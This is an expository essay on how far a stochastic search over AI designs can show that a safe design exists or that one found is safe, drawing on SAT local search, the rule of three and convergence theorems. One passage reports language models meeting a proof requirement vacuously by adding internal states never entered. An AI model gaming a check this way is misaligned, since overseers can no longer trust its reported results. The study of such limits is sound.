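# Judging the safety of AI designs found by random search when nothing proves that no failure exists

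## The problem of finding a safe AI design by random search

A search over AI designs generates many candidate versions of an AI system, scores each one and keeps those that score well. A *design* here is whatever the search varies and returns: a trained model, a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions), a training method, or the program code around a model. The search is *stochastic* if it generates candidates partly at random.

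Three forms of this search are in use today. In evolutionary search over agent code, each step picks a coding agent (a language model plus the program that lets it edit files and run commands) from an archive, has it rewrite its own code, and scores the new version on programming tasks. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised one model's score on the Polyglot coding benchmark from 50.8% to 93.3% this way, without changing the model itself. In automated search over training methods, AI agents propose a way to train a model, run it and check the score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the reported method against a failure such as deception was the best of roughly 150. Training is also a search over policies, since learning algorithms "search through a space of possible parameters" (Hubinger, van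 Merwijk and colleagues, 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*). The algorithm usually follows the slope of the objective, but *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) describes successful fine-tuning of models with billions of parameters by random variation, with populations of only 30.

None of these procedures proves anything about the design it returns. An older proposal, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, was to rewrite its own software only after proving that the change was beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding-agent search that Liu and colleagues build on, also rewrites itself, but without requiring a proof. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes benchmark evaluation as the substitute for proof. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), the search first tests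 a new agent on 10 tasks, and on more only if the agent clears a threshold.

This is a reasonable trade for capability, because an agent that solves most programming tasks is useful even if it fails at some. Safety can require more. It needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and it concerns *scenarios*, the situations in which a design runs and someone judges it safe or unsafe. The strongest result one could hope to establish is that some design meets the specification in every scenario. A high score on a sample of scenarios falls well short of that.

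### Existence and nonexistence

One example is enough to prove that something exists, but proving that nothing of the kind exists requires ruling out every candidate. A puzzle about colouring numbers shows the difference. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to n so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour, where a and b may be the same number. With two colours and n = 4, one solution is to colour 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. Anyone can prove that this works by checking the four sums involved: 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 4.

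For n = 5 no valid colouring exists, and proving this requires ruling out all 32 colourings rather than giving one example. We can assume 1 is red, because if it is blue we can swap the colours throughout. Then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. But 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it cannot be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

That argument takes a few lines, but nobody knows a comparably short one for five colours. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) writes the puzzle as a logical formula, a list of conditions on true-or-false variables that can be satisfied exactly when a permitted colouring exists. For n = 160, a computer finds a permitted colouring in less than a minute. For n = 161 there is none, and proving this took over 14 years of processor time. The proof fills more than two petabytes (two million gigabytes), and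 checking it took just over 36 more years of processor time.

Both the colouring and the giant proof are *certificates*: pieces of evidence that a simple, trusted procedure can check and that settle a claim. The proof is a *nonexistence certificate*. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has names for the two sides. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Does this formula have a satisfying assignment?" is such a question. coNP is the class where every "no" has one; "does every assignment fail?" belongs there, since one assignment that works refutes it. ("Short" means that the length grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

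No one knows whether the "yes" answers in coNP always have short certificates too. Most theorists think that they do not, a conjecture written as NP ≠ coNP. If they are right, no proof system can supply a short nonexistence certificate for every formula that has no solution. This asymmetry concerns the worst case, and many such formulas will still have short certificates, as the five numbers in two colours do.

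### Two certificates that can be missing

"There is a design that is safe in every scenario" puts one kind of claim inside the other. "There is a design" is a claim of existence. "Safe in every scenario" means that no unsafe scenario exists for that design, which is a claim of nonexistence. The evidence that would settle each part is different:

| Claim | What settles it if it is true | What settles it if it is false |
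|---|---|---|
| This design has an unsafe scenario | One unsafe scenario | A proof that covers all scenarios |
| The space of designs holds a safe one | A design, with a proof that covers all its scenarios | An unsafe scenario for each design in the space, or a general argument |
| The space holds a better design than this one | One design that is demonstrably better | A proof that covers every other design |

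So a person who runs a stochastic search can lack two proofs of nonexistence. The first would show that the design space contains no safe design, if the search found none, or no better design, if it found one. The second would show that the chosen design is safe in every scenario.

Stochastic search does not prove anything about the search space as a whole. *Incomplete Algorithms* (Kautz, Sabharwal and Selman, 2008) describes the standard random methods for logical formulas, which either produce a solution or report failure, but never declare that the formula has no solution. Proving optimality is no easier. Kautz and colleagues point out that when the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible, one can quickly check whether the best assignment found satisfies all of them, but checking that no other assignment does better is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

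In the colouring puzzle, a computer can verify any colouring the search finds, because the list of sums is short enough to check in full. An AI system usually has far too many possible scenarios for that. Even prompts of only 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) from a vocabulary of 100,000 number 10^500. The search therefore scores each design on a sample of scenarios and returns one that behaved well on the sample. That design is a candidate for a safe one, but it could still fail in a scenario outside the sample.

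In the formal verification of neural networks, a proof that no failure exists can be far longer than a proof that one does. An input on which the network violates its specification is enough to prove failure, since one can "simply run it through the network" (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025). To prove that no such input exists, a verifier splits the problem into cases and produces a tree that records every split and shows that each final case is impossible. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of this tree could be exponential in the number of neurons. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) observes that a general way to keep such proofs short would amount to a proof that NP = coNP.

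Searching for a safe design is one complexity level above checking a given design. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) studied classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. Here, a classifier is "safe" on a given input if no small change to that input changes its category. Deciding whether a harmful change exists is NP-complete (among the hardest problems in NP), and deciding that none exists is coNP-complete. Deciding whether any network parameters rule out all harmful changes, even for one input, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Theorists believe that the class Σ₂ᵖ is strictly harder than NP. Even a machine that could answer any NP question in a single step would have no known fast method for solving Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems.

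How far these theorems apply in practice is debatable, because they concern the worst case. Marro and Lombardi construct the hard networks for the proofs, without regard to how likely training is to produce them. They conjecture that the gap also exists in practice, partly because logical problems of the form "there is an x such that for all y" are much harder to solve in practice than plain satisfiability, but this is an argument by analogy. Some networks do have manageable proofs. On the usual assumptions, though, the theorems rule out a fast general method that always produces the certificate along with the design.

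Without the certificate about the space, a developer whose search has failed cannot tell whether to keep looking, widen the space or relax the specification. If the search succeeds, the developer still cannot rule out a failure in use without the certificate about the design. This second difficulty also arises in security research. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that one successful path is enough to establish an attack on an agent that updates its own memory and tools, whereas a claim of recovery has to deal with every relevant place where the harmful influence could become active again.

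### The chance that every draw misses

When the certificates are missing, repeated random draws still carry some information, and one short calculation gives the amount. Suppose that a random draw lands in some set with probability p. It misses with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance that n of them all miss is

(1 − p)^n.

Now suppose that p is unknown and all n draws have missed. This outcome is unlikely if p is large. It has a 5% chance when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, makes 3/n an approximate 95% upper bound on p after n misses. The bound is 1% after 300 misses and 0.1% after 3,000, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million. For small n, the approximation slightly overstates the bound. After ten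 misses it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The bound means that if p were larger than 3/n, the chance of n misses in a row would be less than about 5%. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that p is below 3/n. That probability depends on how likely small values of p were before the search, which we cannot learn from the n draws alone.

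The same formula applies to three different sets, one of which is the safe designs in a space. In that case, p is the share of the search's proposals that are safe, and n is the number of designs tried. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured a similar share for capability. They added random noise to the weights of a trained language model and recorded how often the altered model did better on a task by some margin. They call this hit rate of random guessing "solution density" and found that it rises with model size. It also seems to vary considerably between models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the experiment with 300 random changes at several noise levels and found versions that did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for 12 of 18 models.

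The set can also be the top-ranked designs, such as the best 1% of everything the search might propose. Then p is 1% by definition, and one solves for n instead. A sample of 299 independent draws has a 95% chance of including at least one design from the top 1%.

The set can also be the failures of a single design. The draws are then test scenarios from a *scenario distribution*, which gives the probability of each kind of scenario, and p is the design's *failure probability*, the chance that it behaves unsafely in a scenario drawn that way. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the calculation to safety tests of AI models and gets the same number: 299 tests with no harmful result are needed to keep the chance of clearing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. Drug regulators have relied on the rule for much longer. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings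 of investigating safety signals* explains that when a trial records no case of a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is 3 divided by the number of patients, and that the absence of cases does not imply that the drug is free of the effect.

This reasoning requires independent draws from the distribution that the conclusion is about. Gan and Isola's random changes to the weights fit that description well, but evolutionary search does not. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a parent with a probability that rises with the parent's score and falls with the number of its existing offspring. The chance of a hit therefore changes as the archive grows, and there is no single p for the formula to bound.

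### A running example

Suppose a developer has one million candidate configurations of an AI system. Of these, 1,000 are safe, meaning that they never fail, and each of the other 999,000 fails in 1% of scenarios. The developer tests each configuration on 300 scenarios, drawn independently from the scenario distribution, and sees only whether it failed in any of them. Nothing else distinguishes the safe configurations from the rest.

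The number 300 comes from the rule of three. It takes about 300 tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability of one configuration picked in advance is at most 1%. A million candidates is a large search by current standards. Gan and Isola used 5,000 random guesses in one of their main comparisons, and the automated search over training methods scored about 150. The other simplifications make the developer's task easier than it would be in practice. Real failure probabilities vary widely instead of falling into two groups, the judge of each test can be wrong, and nobody knows beforehand that one configuration in 1,000 is safe, or that any is.

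## What a failed search says about whether a safe design exists

When a search ends without finding a safe design, either the search space contains none or the search missed any that exist. The strength of the evidence that none exists depends on F, the probability that the search would have found a safe design by now if there were one. The search always fails if there is no safe design, and fails with probability 1 − F if there is one. Suppose a developer initially considers the two cases equally likely. If F is 95%, a failed search lowers the probability that a safe design exists to 0.05/1.05, or just under 5%. If F is 10%, the probability falls only to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. So a failed search is strong evidence that no safe design exists only if the developer has good reason to believe that F is high.

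### A search that can never reach an existing solution

Researchers have studied F most closely for the satisfiability problem, the search for values that satisfy a logical formula like Heule's for the colouring puzzle. Each condition in such a formula, called a clause, has the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and holds if at least one of its parts does. In the colouring puzzle, each sum gives two clauses, one requiring at least one of its numbers to be red and the other requiring at least one to be blue.

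GSAT, an algorithm from 1992, searches as follows:

1. Give every variable a random value.
2. If all clauses hold, return the assignment.
3. Otherwise, count for each variable how many clauses would fail after changing its value. Change a variable for which this count is lowest, even if the count is no better than the present one.
4. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of changes, start again from step 1, and after a fixed number of starts, report failure.

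Kautz and colleagues describe a typical run as rapid improvement followed by long stretches of sideways moves, which leave the number of failed clauses unchanged. WalkSAT, a successor, picks a failed clause at random and changes one of its variables. If it can change a variable without breaking a clause that currently holds, it changes that one. Otherwise, with a fixed probability, it changes a random variable from the clause, and the rest of the time it changes the variable that breaks the fewest clauses.

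Both algorithms are *incomplete* because neither can report that a formula has no solution. A *complete search* always finds a solution if there is one and otherwise correctly reports that there is none.

*On the Run-time Behaviour of Stochastic Local Search Algorithms for SAT* (Hoos, 1999) divides incomplete algorithms by what happens to F as the running time grows. A search is *probabilistically approximately complete* if, for every problem that has a solution, its chance of finding one tends to one as the running time grows without limit. It is *essentially incomplete* if, for at least one solvable problem, that chance tends to less than one. These definitions cover only algorithms whose answers are always correct. A search that accepts AI designs based on a sample of scenarios does not meet that condition, so the results below apply only when it finds nothing.

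Hoos proved that GSAT without restarts is essentially incomplete, using a formula with ten clauses and five variables, x₁, x₂, y, z₁ and z₂. Its solutions are the eight assignments in which x₁ and x₂ are both true. If GSAT starts with both false, exactly one clause fails, which is "x₁ or x₂ or y" if y is false and "x₁ or x₂ or not y" if y is true. Making either x₁ or x₂ true repairs this clause but breaks two of the remaining eight, which together rule out any difference between x₁ and x₂. Changing y repairs the failed clause but breaks the other clause of the pair, and changing z₁ or z₂ doesn't affect how many clauses fail. Since GSAT always makes a change that leaves the fewest failed clauses, it keeps changing y, z₁ and z₂ forever, two steps away from a solution.

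The formula is small enough to work out F exactly. Of the 32 possible starting points, 8 are solutions, 16 lead GSAT to a solution in one step, and 8 are in the trap. F is therefore 75% after one step and stays there however long GSAT runs.

A search over AI designs can run into the same obstacle. Suppose a design becomes safe only when two of its parts change together, and either change alone lowers its score. A search that changes one part at a time, and never accepts a lower score when it can keep its current one, will not find the safe design. Random restarts would solve the problem in Hoos's formula, since ten starts would all land in the trap only about once in a million times. But Hoos notes that the general guarantee from restarts holds only over running times even longer than those of blind guessing.

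### Convergence without a deadline

Another remedy is to mix in random-walk steps, which pick a failed clause at random and change a random variable in it, whatever the effect on the count. In the trap above, such a step changes x₁ or x₂ two times out of three, and GSAT's ordinary rule then completes the solution. Hoos proved that any local search for satisfiability becomes probabilistically approximately complete if every step has at least some fixed probability p > 0 of being a random-walk step.

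The proof also gives a bound. Take an assignment that is not a solution, and let s be the solution that differs from it in the fewest variables. Any clause that now fails must contain a variable on which the two differ, because s satisfies that clause. Changing this variable brings the search one step closer to s. If the formula has k clauses with at most l variables each, the next step does this with probability at least p/(kl). The search needs at most n such steps in a row, where n is the number of variables, so it reaches a solution within n steps with probability at least

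p′ = [p/(kl)]^n.

Dividing a run of t steps into blocks of n, and rounding t/n down, gives

F ≥ 1 − (1 − p′)^(t/n).

As t grows, this tends to one. Consider a small formula with 20 variables and 85 clauses of 3 variables each, and let half of all steps be random-walk steps. Then p/(kl) = 0.5/255, or about 0.002, and p′ is about 10^−54. To guarantee an F of 50%, the search would need about 2 × 10^55 steps, which would take more than 10^38 years at a billion steps per second. Yet the formula has only about a million possible assignments, so a computer could check them all in a moment.

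The bound is loose, partly because it includes an unnecessary factor k. Every failed clause contains a variable on which the assignment and s differ, so it does not matter which clause the step picks. Removing k raises p′ to (1/6)^20, or about 3 × 10^−16, which is still far below the one-in-a-million chance of hitting a single solution with one blind guess.

Actual running times are much shorter. Hoos ran several algorithms without restarts on problems he knew to be solvable, with step limits at least ten times the length of the longest successful run. WalkSAT and GSAT with random-walk steps solved each of 1,000 hard graph-colouring problems in every run, taking fewer than 10,000 steps on average. Three variants of WalkSAT that Hoos had proved essentially incomplete missed the solutions to 27, 9 and 6 of these problems in some runs, even with ten million steps. One of the three, R-Novelty,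 solved a large planning problem in only 28 of 1,000 runs of 100 million steps each. After Hoos made 1% of its steps random-walk steps, all 1,000 runs succeeded, taking about 8 million steps on average.

So the difference between the two kinds of incomplete search is visible in practice on these benchmarks. But a developer who relies on the running times is assuming that the new problem resembles the benchmarks, since the theorem guarantees almost nothing over 10,000 steps. A search can also perform well without such a theorem, as WalkSAT never stagnated in these experiments even though Hoos could not prove that it converges.

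Other kinds of stochastic search also have convergence theorems, with their own conditions. Simulated annealing, which minimises a cost, always accepts a change that lowers the cost and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls over time. *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (Hajek, 1988) gives the exact condition under which the probability of being at a minimum-cost state tends to one. The depth of a trap is the rise in cost that the search must accept before it can reach a lower-cost state, and d* is the depth of the deepest trap. T must fall to zero slowly enough that the sum of e^(−d*/T) over all steps is infinite. *Probability and Algorithms* (1992), a survey volume, explains that each attempt to leave the deepest trap succeeds with a probability of about e^(−d*/T), and that the sum is infinite exactly when infinitely many attempts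 will succeed.

The schedule T = c/ln(1 + t) satisfies this if c is at least d*. If d* = 10 and c = 10, the temperature falls to 1 after about 22,000 steps, to 0.5 after about 485 million, and to 0.25 after about 2 × 10^17. In practice, people often cool faster than this and lose the guarantee. To choose c safely, they would also need to know the depth of traps they have not yet explored.

Whether an evolutionary algorithm converges to the optimum depends on whether it keeps the best solution it has found. Rudolph (1994), in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, proved that a population of bit strings that recombine, mutate and reproduce in proportion to their scores never converges to the optimum. Mutation can turn any population into any other in a single generation, so the algorithm keeps finding the optimum and losing it again. *Linear analysis of genetic algorithms*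 extends this result to several common ways of rescaling the scores. If the algorithm stores the best solution found so far, however, the probability that the stored solution is optimal tends to one. Rudolph's proof assumes a finite space, a fixed mutation rate strictly between zero and one, and an objective that does not change.

The coding-agent searches described earlier also keep an archive of past designs, but Rudolph's theorem does not automatically apply to them. The proof would carry over only if the language model that writes the changes had at least some fixed chance of eventually producing each design in the space, starting from any archive. The proof also requires exact scores, and a score from ten programming tasks is inexact.

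Even where these theorems apply, they do not give a time at which to stop. They describe only the limit, which is the same however badly the search does in its first trillion steps. For any running time, there may be solvable problems on which the search would almost certainly still be failing. To conclude anything from a failure, a developer needs a lower bound on F at a stated time, and the bound must hold for every problem the developer might face.

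Some searches have such a bound. Kautz and colleagues cite a result by Uwe Schöning on a simple local search that restarts after every 3n changes. On solvable formulas with three variables per clause, its expected running time is (4/3)^n, apart from factors that grow much more slowly. For 100 variables this is about 3 × 10^12, compared with 10^30 possible assignments. Markov's inequality converts an expected time into a lower bound on F. If a search takes B steps on average, it has at most a 5% chance of needing more than 20B. If it has found nothing after 20B steps, F is at least 95%, and the failure is real evidence that no solution exists.

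### No free lunch

Schöning's bound depends on the form of the problem. Without any such restriction, David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem of 1997 shows that no search has an advantage. Let X be a finite set of designs and Y a finite set of scores, and consider every function f that assigns a score to each design. A search evaluates designs one at a time, may use the scores it has already seen to choose the next design, and never evaluates the same design twice. Then for any two searches a₁ and a₂, any number of evaluations m, and any sequence d of m scores,

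Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over all functions f. In other words, if every function is equally likely, all searches have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores. Later work showed that this equality holds exactly when shuffling the designs leaves the probabilities of the functions unchanged.

Suppose there are three designs, each either safe or unsafe, and all eight ways to assign the labels are equally likely. If a search tries two designs and finds both unsafe, two of the eight assignments remain, and the third design is safe in one of them. Its chance of being safe is still one half, as it was before the search. Even with a million designs, if all assignments are equally likely, the failures don't change the chance that any untried design is safe.

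The standard reply is that real problems have patterns. Almost all functions on a large space have none, and can only be written down by listing every score. For designs described by 300 bits, the list would have 2^300 entries, more than some estimates of the number of bits the observable universe could store. Any scoring function that a developer can compute has a far shorter description, and similar designs often get similar scores. Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener answered with an "almost no free lunch" theorem, which they took to show that the difficulty mostly remains in practice.

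The reply is right that search can beat guessing, as experience with WalkSAT shows, but it is less help to a developer whose search has failed. To get a value for F, the developer has to know what structure the space has and that this search makes use of it, because structure can also hinder a search. In Hoos's ten-clause formula, the structure keeps GSAT away from the solution.

### What uniform draws can rule out

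F can be calculated without knowing anything about the structure if the search picks designs uniformly at random, so that every design in the space is equally likely at every draw. If a share q of the space is safe, the calculation in the previous section gives a probability of (1 − q)^t that all t draws miss. The formula holds however the safe designs are arranged, because the randomness comes from the draws rather than the problem.

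Suppose a developer with no prior knowledge of a space of one million configurations draws 3,000 of them uniformly at random and finds every one unsafe. The developer can then be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the space is safe, which still leaves room for 1,000 safe configurations. To be 95% confident that none is safe, the developer would need about three million draws, or 950,000 if no configuration is drawn twice. It would make more sense to check all one million, which would prove whether a safe configuration exists.

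If the draws are not uniform, the bound applies only to the share of the search's proposals that are safe, which can be very different from the share of all designs in the space that are safe. Suppose that a tenth of all possible training methods are safe, but the language model that proposes them produces a safe one only once in 100,000 attempts. Then 3,000 failures in a row are likely, and a developer who applied the bound to the whole space would underestimate the share of safe methods by a factor of at least 100.

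The bound also weakens if the check rejects designs that are in fact safe. Let r be the probability that it does so. A draw then produces an accepted safe design with probability q(1 − r), and the rule of three gives a bound on this product, so that

q ≤ 3/(t(1 − r)).

Small error rates in judging single scenarios can make r large. Suppose the developer tests each configuration on 300 scenarios and rejects it after one failure. Suppose also that the judge mistakes safe behaviour for unsafe in 1% of scenarios, independently. A perfectly safe configuration then passes all 300 tests with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. The bound after 3,000 draws rises from 0.1% to about 2%, or 20,000 configurations in a space of a million. If the judge reliably marks as unsafe something that every safe design does, r is one and the failed search gives no information about q.

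### Local search for a proof of nonexistence

One can also search directly for a proof that no solution exists, instead of estimating F. In 1997 Bart Selman, Henry Kautz and David McAllester challenged the field to do this with stochastic local search. *Refutation by Randomised General Resolution* (Prestwich and Lynce, 2007) describes Ranger, the first answer to this challenge. Ranger searches through sets of clauses instead of assignments, and combines clauses by a rule called resolution. For example, "b or c" follows from "a or b or c" and "not a or b or c", since a is either true or false. If a series of such steps ends in the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, the original formula has no solution.

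One of their examples has five clauses: "a or b or c", "not a or b or c", "a or not c", "not a or not c" and "not b or c". The first two give "b or c", and combining this with the fifth gives "c". The third and fourth give "not c", which contradicts "c", so four resolution steps prove that the five clauses can't all be true. Ranger searches for such a sequence at random. It holds a fixed number of clauses in memory, and at each step it either brings in a clause from the original formula or resolves two that it holds, preferring short results.

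With suitable settings, Ranger will eventually refute any formula that has no solution, and it needs room for only n + 1 clauses, but this can take a very long time. Prestwich and Lynce hid a contradiction with a 15-step refutation inside a random formula with 600 variables. Ranger found it in about a second, while several complete solvers needed tens of minutes or more. But Ranger did very badly on ordinary random formulas without solutions, probably because their refutations are extremely long. *On Improving Local Search for Unsatisfiability* (Pereira, Lynce and Prestwich, 2009) reports tests on 100 such formulas with only 50 variables each. Ranger refuted them in 20% of cases within 1,000 seconds, while Gunsat, a rival that chooses its steps more carefully, refuted them in 59.3%.

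Ranger has the reverse of GSAT's defect. Its success proves that there is no solution, but when it fails, there may or may not be one. To be complete in both directions, a local search has to record what it has excluded. Fang and Ruml built such a search in *Complete Local Search for Propositional Satisfiability* (2004). Whenever it gets stuck, it derives a new clause from the existing ones and adds it to the formula, which changes the search landscape around it. They proved that once it has added every clause that follows from the formula, there are no traps left, and if there is no solution, the empty clause is among them. This can take a lot of memory, because up to 3^n clauses may follow. The algorithm solved 209 of 996 problems from a 2003 solver competition, including 56 that had no solution. Satzoo, which works through a tree of cases, solved 293.

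When a modern complete solver reports that no solution exists, it can also write out the clauses it derived, so that a separate and much simpler program can check them. Nobody then has to trust the solver itself. The checker assumes that a clause is false and follows the consequences until they contradict each other. The colouring puzzle with five numbers has a two-line refutation. The first line is the clause "1 is blue", because assuming that 1 is red leads to the contradiction shown earlier. The second is the empty clause, because 1 now has to be blue and the same argument with the colours swapped gives a contradiction. Heule's two-petabyte proof for 161 numbers is a list of the same general kind.

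A developer with such a list would know that the space contains no safe design and could stop looking. But to get one, the developer must first write the whole space and the specification as a formula. The statement that some design is safe in every scenario is a satisfiability problem only if the scenarios are few enough to write out one by one. The list would also cover only the space and the specification as written. If the specification is too strict, the solver may correctly prove that no design meets it, even though there is one that people would accept as safe.

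### Runtime bounds written by language models

For most searches, nobody has worked out a bound like Schöning's, because the proofs are difficult and each algorithm needs its own. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had language models do this work. For a given class of problems, the model invents a randomised search algorithm and proves an upper bound on the expected number of designs the algorithm evaluates before finding the best one. Lean, a formal proof checker, verifies the proof. Lehre does not compare the algorithms by running them.

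The proofs use a "potential", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the search is from its goal and is 0 only at an optimum. In every other state the search can reach, the potential must fall by at least ε with probability at least p, rise with probability at most p/2, and rise by more than ε with probability at most εp/4. The average fall per step is then at least εp − εp/2 − εp/4 = εp/4. Since the potential starts at 1 or less, the search needs at most 4/(εp) evaluations on average.

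Of 15 runs with leading models, 12 ended in a complete proof. One of the problems, CycleUncover, was new, so the models could not have seen a solution. The task is to pick as many points as possible on a hidden ring without picking two neighbours, and the score is designed to mislead. A standard evolutionary algorithm, which keeps one candidate and flips each of its n bits with probability 1/n, takes time exponential in n. The model's algorithm tests pairs of points to find out which are neighbours, follows the ring, and picks every second point. It provably takes time at most proportional to n².

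With a bound like this, a failed search can be strong evidence that no safe design exists, even in an enormous space. Suppose that a system has 100 optional components and that a harm score from 0 to 10 depends on which are switched on. Suppose also that the score is submodular, meaning that a component never adds more harm when more of the others are already on. For such functions, one of Lehre's runs produced an algorithm whose expected number of evaluations to reach the lowest possible score is at most about 8.13 × B² × (n + 1)², where n is the number of components and B is the highest possible score. In this example, the bound is 8.3 million. By Markov's inequality, the algorithm has at least a 95% chance of reaching the lowest possible score within 166 million evaluations. If it has not found a harm score of zero by then, the developer has good grounds to think that none of the 2^100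 combinations has one. This conclusion depends on the score being submodular, which the developer would have to establish separately.

The runs also show that a correct proof can establish less than it appears to. On two versions of vertex cover, a problem for which no fast general algorithm is known, the model's algorithm used its evaluations only to learn the details of the problem. It then computed the answer without further evaluations, and Lehre's framework does not count that computation, however long it takes. Another proof showed only a constant-factor improvement over random search. An early version of the system required an algorithm to differ from random search, and models could meet this requirement by adding internal states that the algorithm never enters. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid proofs of the statements it had been given.

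In each case, Lean certifies that for every problem in the class, the searcher reaches a design with the best score within a certain number of evaluations on average. It does not certify that the searcher can recognise such a design, and Lehre's algorithms have no rule for stopping. It also certifies nothing about the design except its score. If the score is the number of failures in 300 test scenarios, the proof bounds the average time needed to find a design with the fewest failures in those 300, but does not establish how that design behaves in any other scenario.

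## How good the best design found is when the optimum is unknown

The best design found by a successful search may still be far from the best possible one. Three quantities describe how good that design is. The *optimality gap* is the difference between its score and the best possible score. Its rank is the share of all designs that score higher. The third is the chance that further search would find a better design.

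A design can rank near the top and still score far below the best one. Suppose that one design in a million scores 95 and the others score between 50 and 60. A design that scores 60 ranks second out of a million but scores 35 points below the best, and another thousand random draws have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the better one.

### Proving a ceiling on the score

Bounding the gap between the best design found and the optimum requires a proof that no design scores above some value U, called a *dual bound*. If the best design found scores s, the optimum lies between s and U, so the gap is at most U − s. If s equals U, the design is provably optimal. Dual bounds usually come from relaxation, which means dropping some of the conditions on a design until the problem is easy to solve exactly. The easier problem still permits every design that the original permits, so its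 best score is at least as high.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, had a language model write programs to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. This puzzle has become a common test of such searches. The best packing they found has a sum of about 2.635983 and beats the best earlier published result by less than one part in 100 million.

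A simple relaxation gives a ceiling for this puzzle. Ignore the shape of the circles and require only that their total area is at most 1:

π(r₁² + r₂² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1.

For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size, so it is at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. The gap is therefore at most 0.241, or 9% of the score. The true gap is probably much smaller, since circles can't fill a square, but proving that would take a tighter argument. A tiny latest improvement doesn't show that the gap is small, because a search stuck far from the optimum also makes tiny improvements.

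Few spaces of AI designs have a useful ceiling on the score. The area argument works because the score is a simple function of the radii. An agent's score comes from running it, and nobody has a formula that relates its code to the share of tasks it solves. The obvious ceiling of 100% does not help a developer who wants to know whether any agent in the space can beat 93%.

A limit on how fast the score can change would also put a ceiling on the best possible score. Suppose a design has one setting between 0 and 1, and the score changes by at most 10 points per unit of change in that setting. If a developer tests 11 evenly spaced values, every other value lies within 0.05 of a tested one, so none can beat the best tested value by more than half a point. With 20 settings, if the score changes by at most 10 points per unit of the largest change in any setting, a grid with the same spacing and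 guarantee has 11^20 points, or about 7 × 10^20. Program code usually has no such limit, since changing one character can reduce the score to zero.

A design sometimes gets the maximum safety score, for example by passing all 300 of its test scenarios, but an unsafe design can also pass them all.

### Rank among random draws

Rank is much easier to bound, because the argument needs no knowledge of how designs relate to scores. The earlier calculation showed that 299 independent random designs have a 95% chance of including one from the top 1%. The general formula comes from control engineering. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, worked out how many samples it takes to assess a controller when the properties of the system it controls are uncertain. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, restate the result. Test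 the controller on N random versions of the system, and let γ be its worst result. If

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − η)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the controller does worse than γ on at most a share η of all versions. For δ = 5%, N is 299 when η is 1% and 2,995 when η is 0.1%.

The same argument works if the random draws are designs and γ is the best score among them. At most a share η of designs then score above γ. This bound can also rank designs found by other kinds of search. If an evolutionary search returns a design that scores at least as high as the best of 2,995 random ones, a developer can be 95% confident that it is in the top 0.1%. The ranking is relative to the distribution from which the random designs were drawn, and the scores must be exact.

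Ordinal optimisation, a design method that Yu-Chi Ho and colleagues developed in the 1990s, also aims for a high-ranking design. It accepts any design that is good enough, such as one in the top 5%. It relies more on comparisons than on precise measurements, because a noisy simulation can often show which of two designs is better long before it gives an accurate score for either. The method keeps a set of promising designs for closer study instead of a single winner. Even a blind choice of 50 designs out of 1,000 has about a 93% chance of including at least one of the best 50, and choosing by rough scores raises that chance.

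A high rank does not make a design safe. In the running example, 1,000 of the million configurations are safe. The top 1% consists of 10,000 configurations, so at least 9,000 of those are unsafe. A sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including a configuration from the top 1%, but only a 26% chance of including a safe one. With 2,995 draws, the chance of including a safe one rises to 95%, but only because the safe share is 0.1%. If just ten configurations were safe, 2,995 draws would include one about 3% of the time, even though the bound on rank would still hold.

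Ordinal optimisation makes sense where scores fall off gradually, as they might for factory schedules, where a schedule in the top 1% may be almost as good as the best. It is a poor fit for a strict requirement that very few designs meet. A developer cannot choose η without knowing how rare safe designs are, and finding that out is the problem described in the previous section.

### Estimating what repeated searches have missed

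For independent random draws, there is an exact answer to how likely further search is to help. Suppose that a developer has tried n designs and will try m more, and that no two have the same score. The best of all n + m is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is among the new ones is

m/(n + m).

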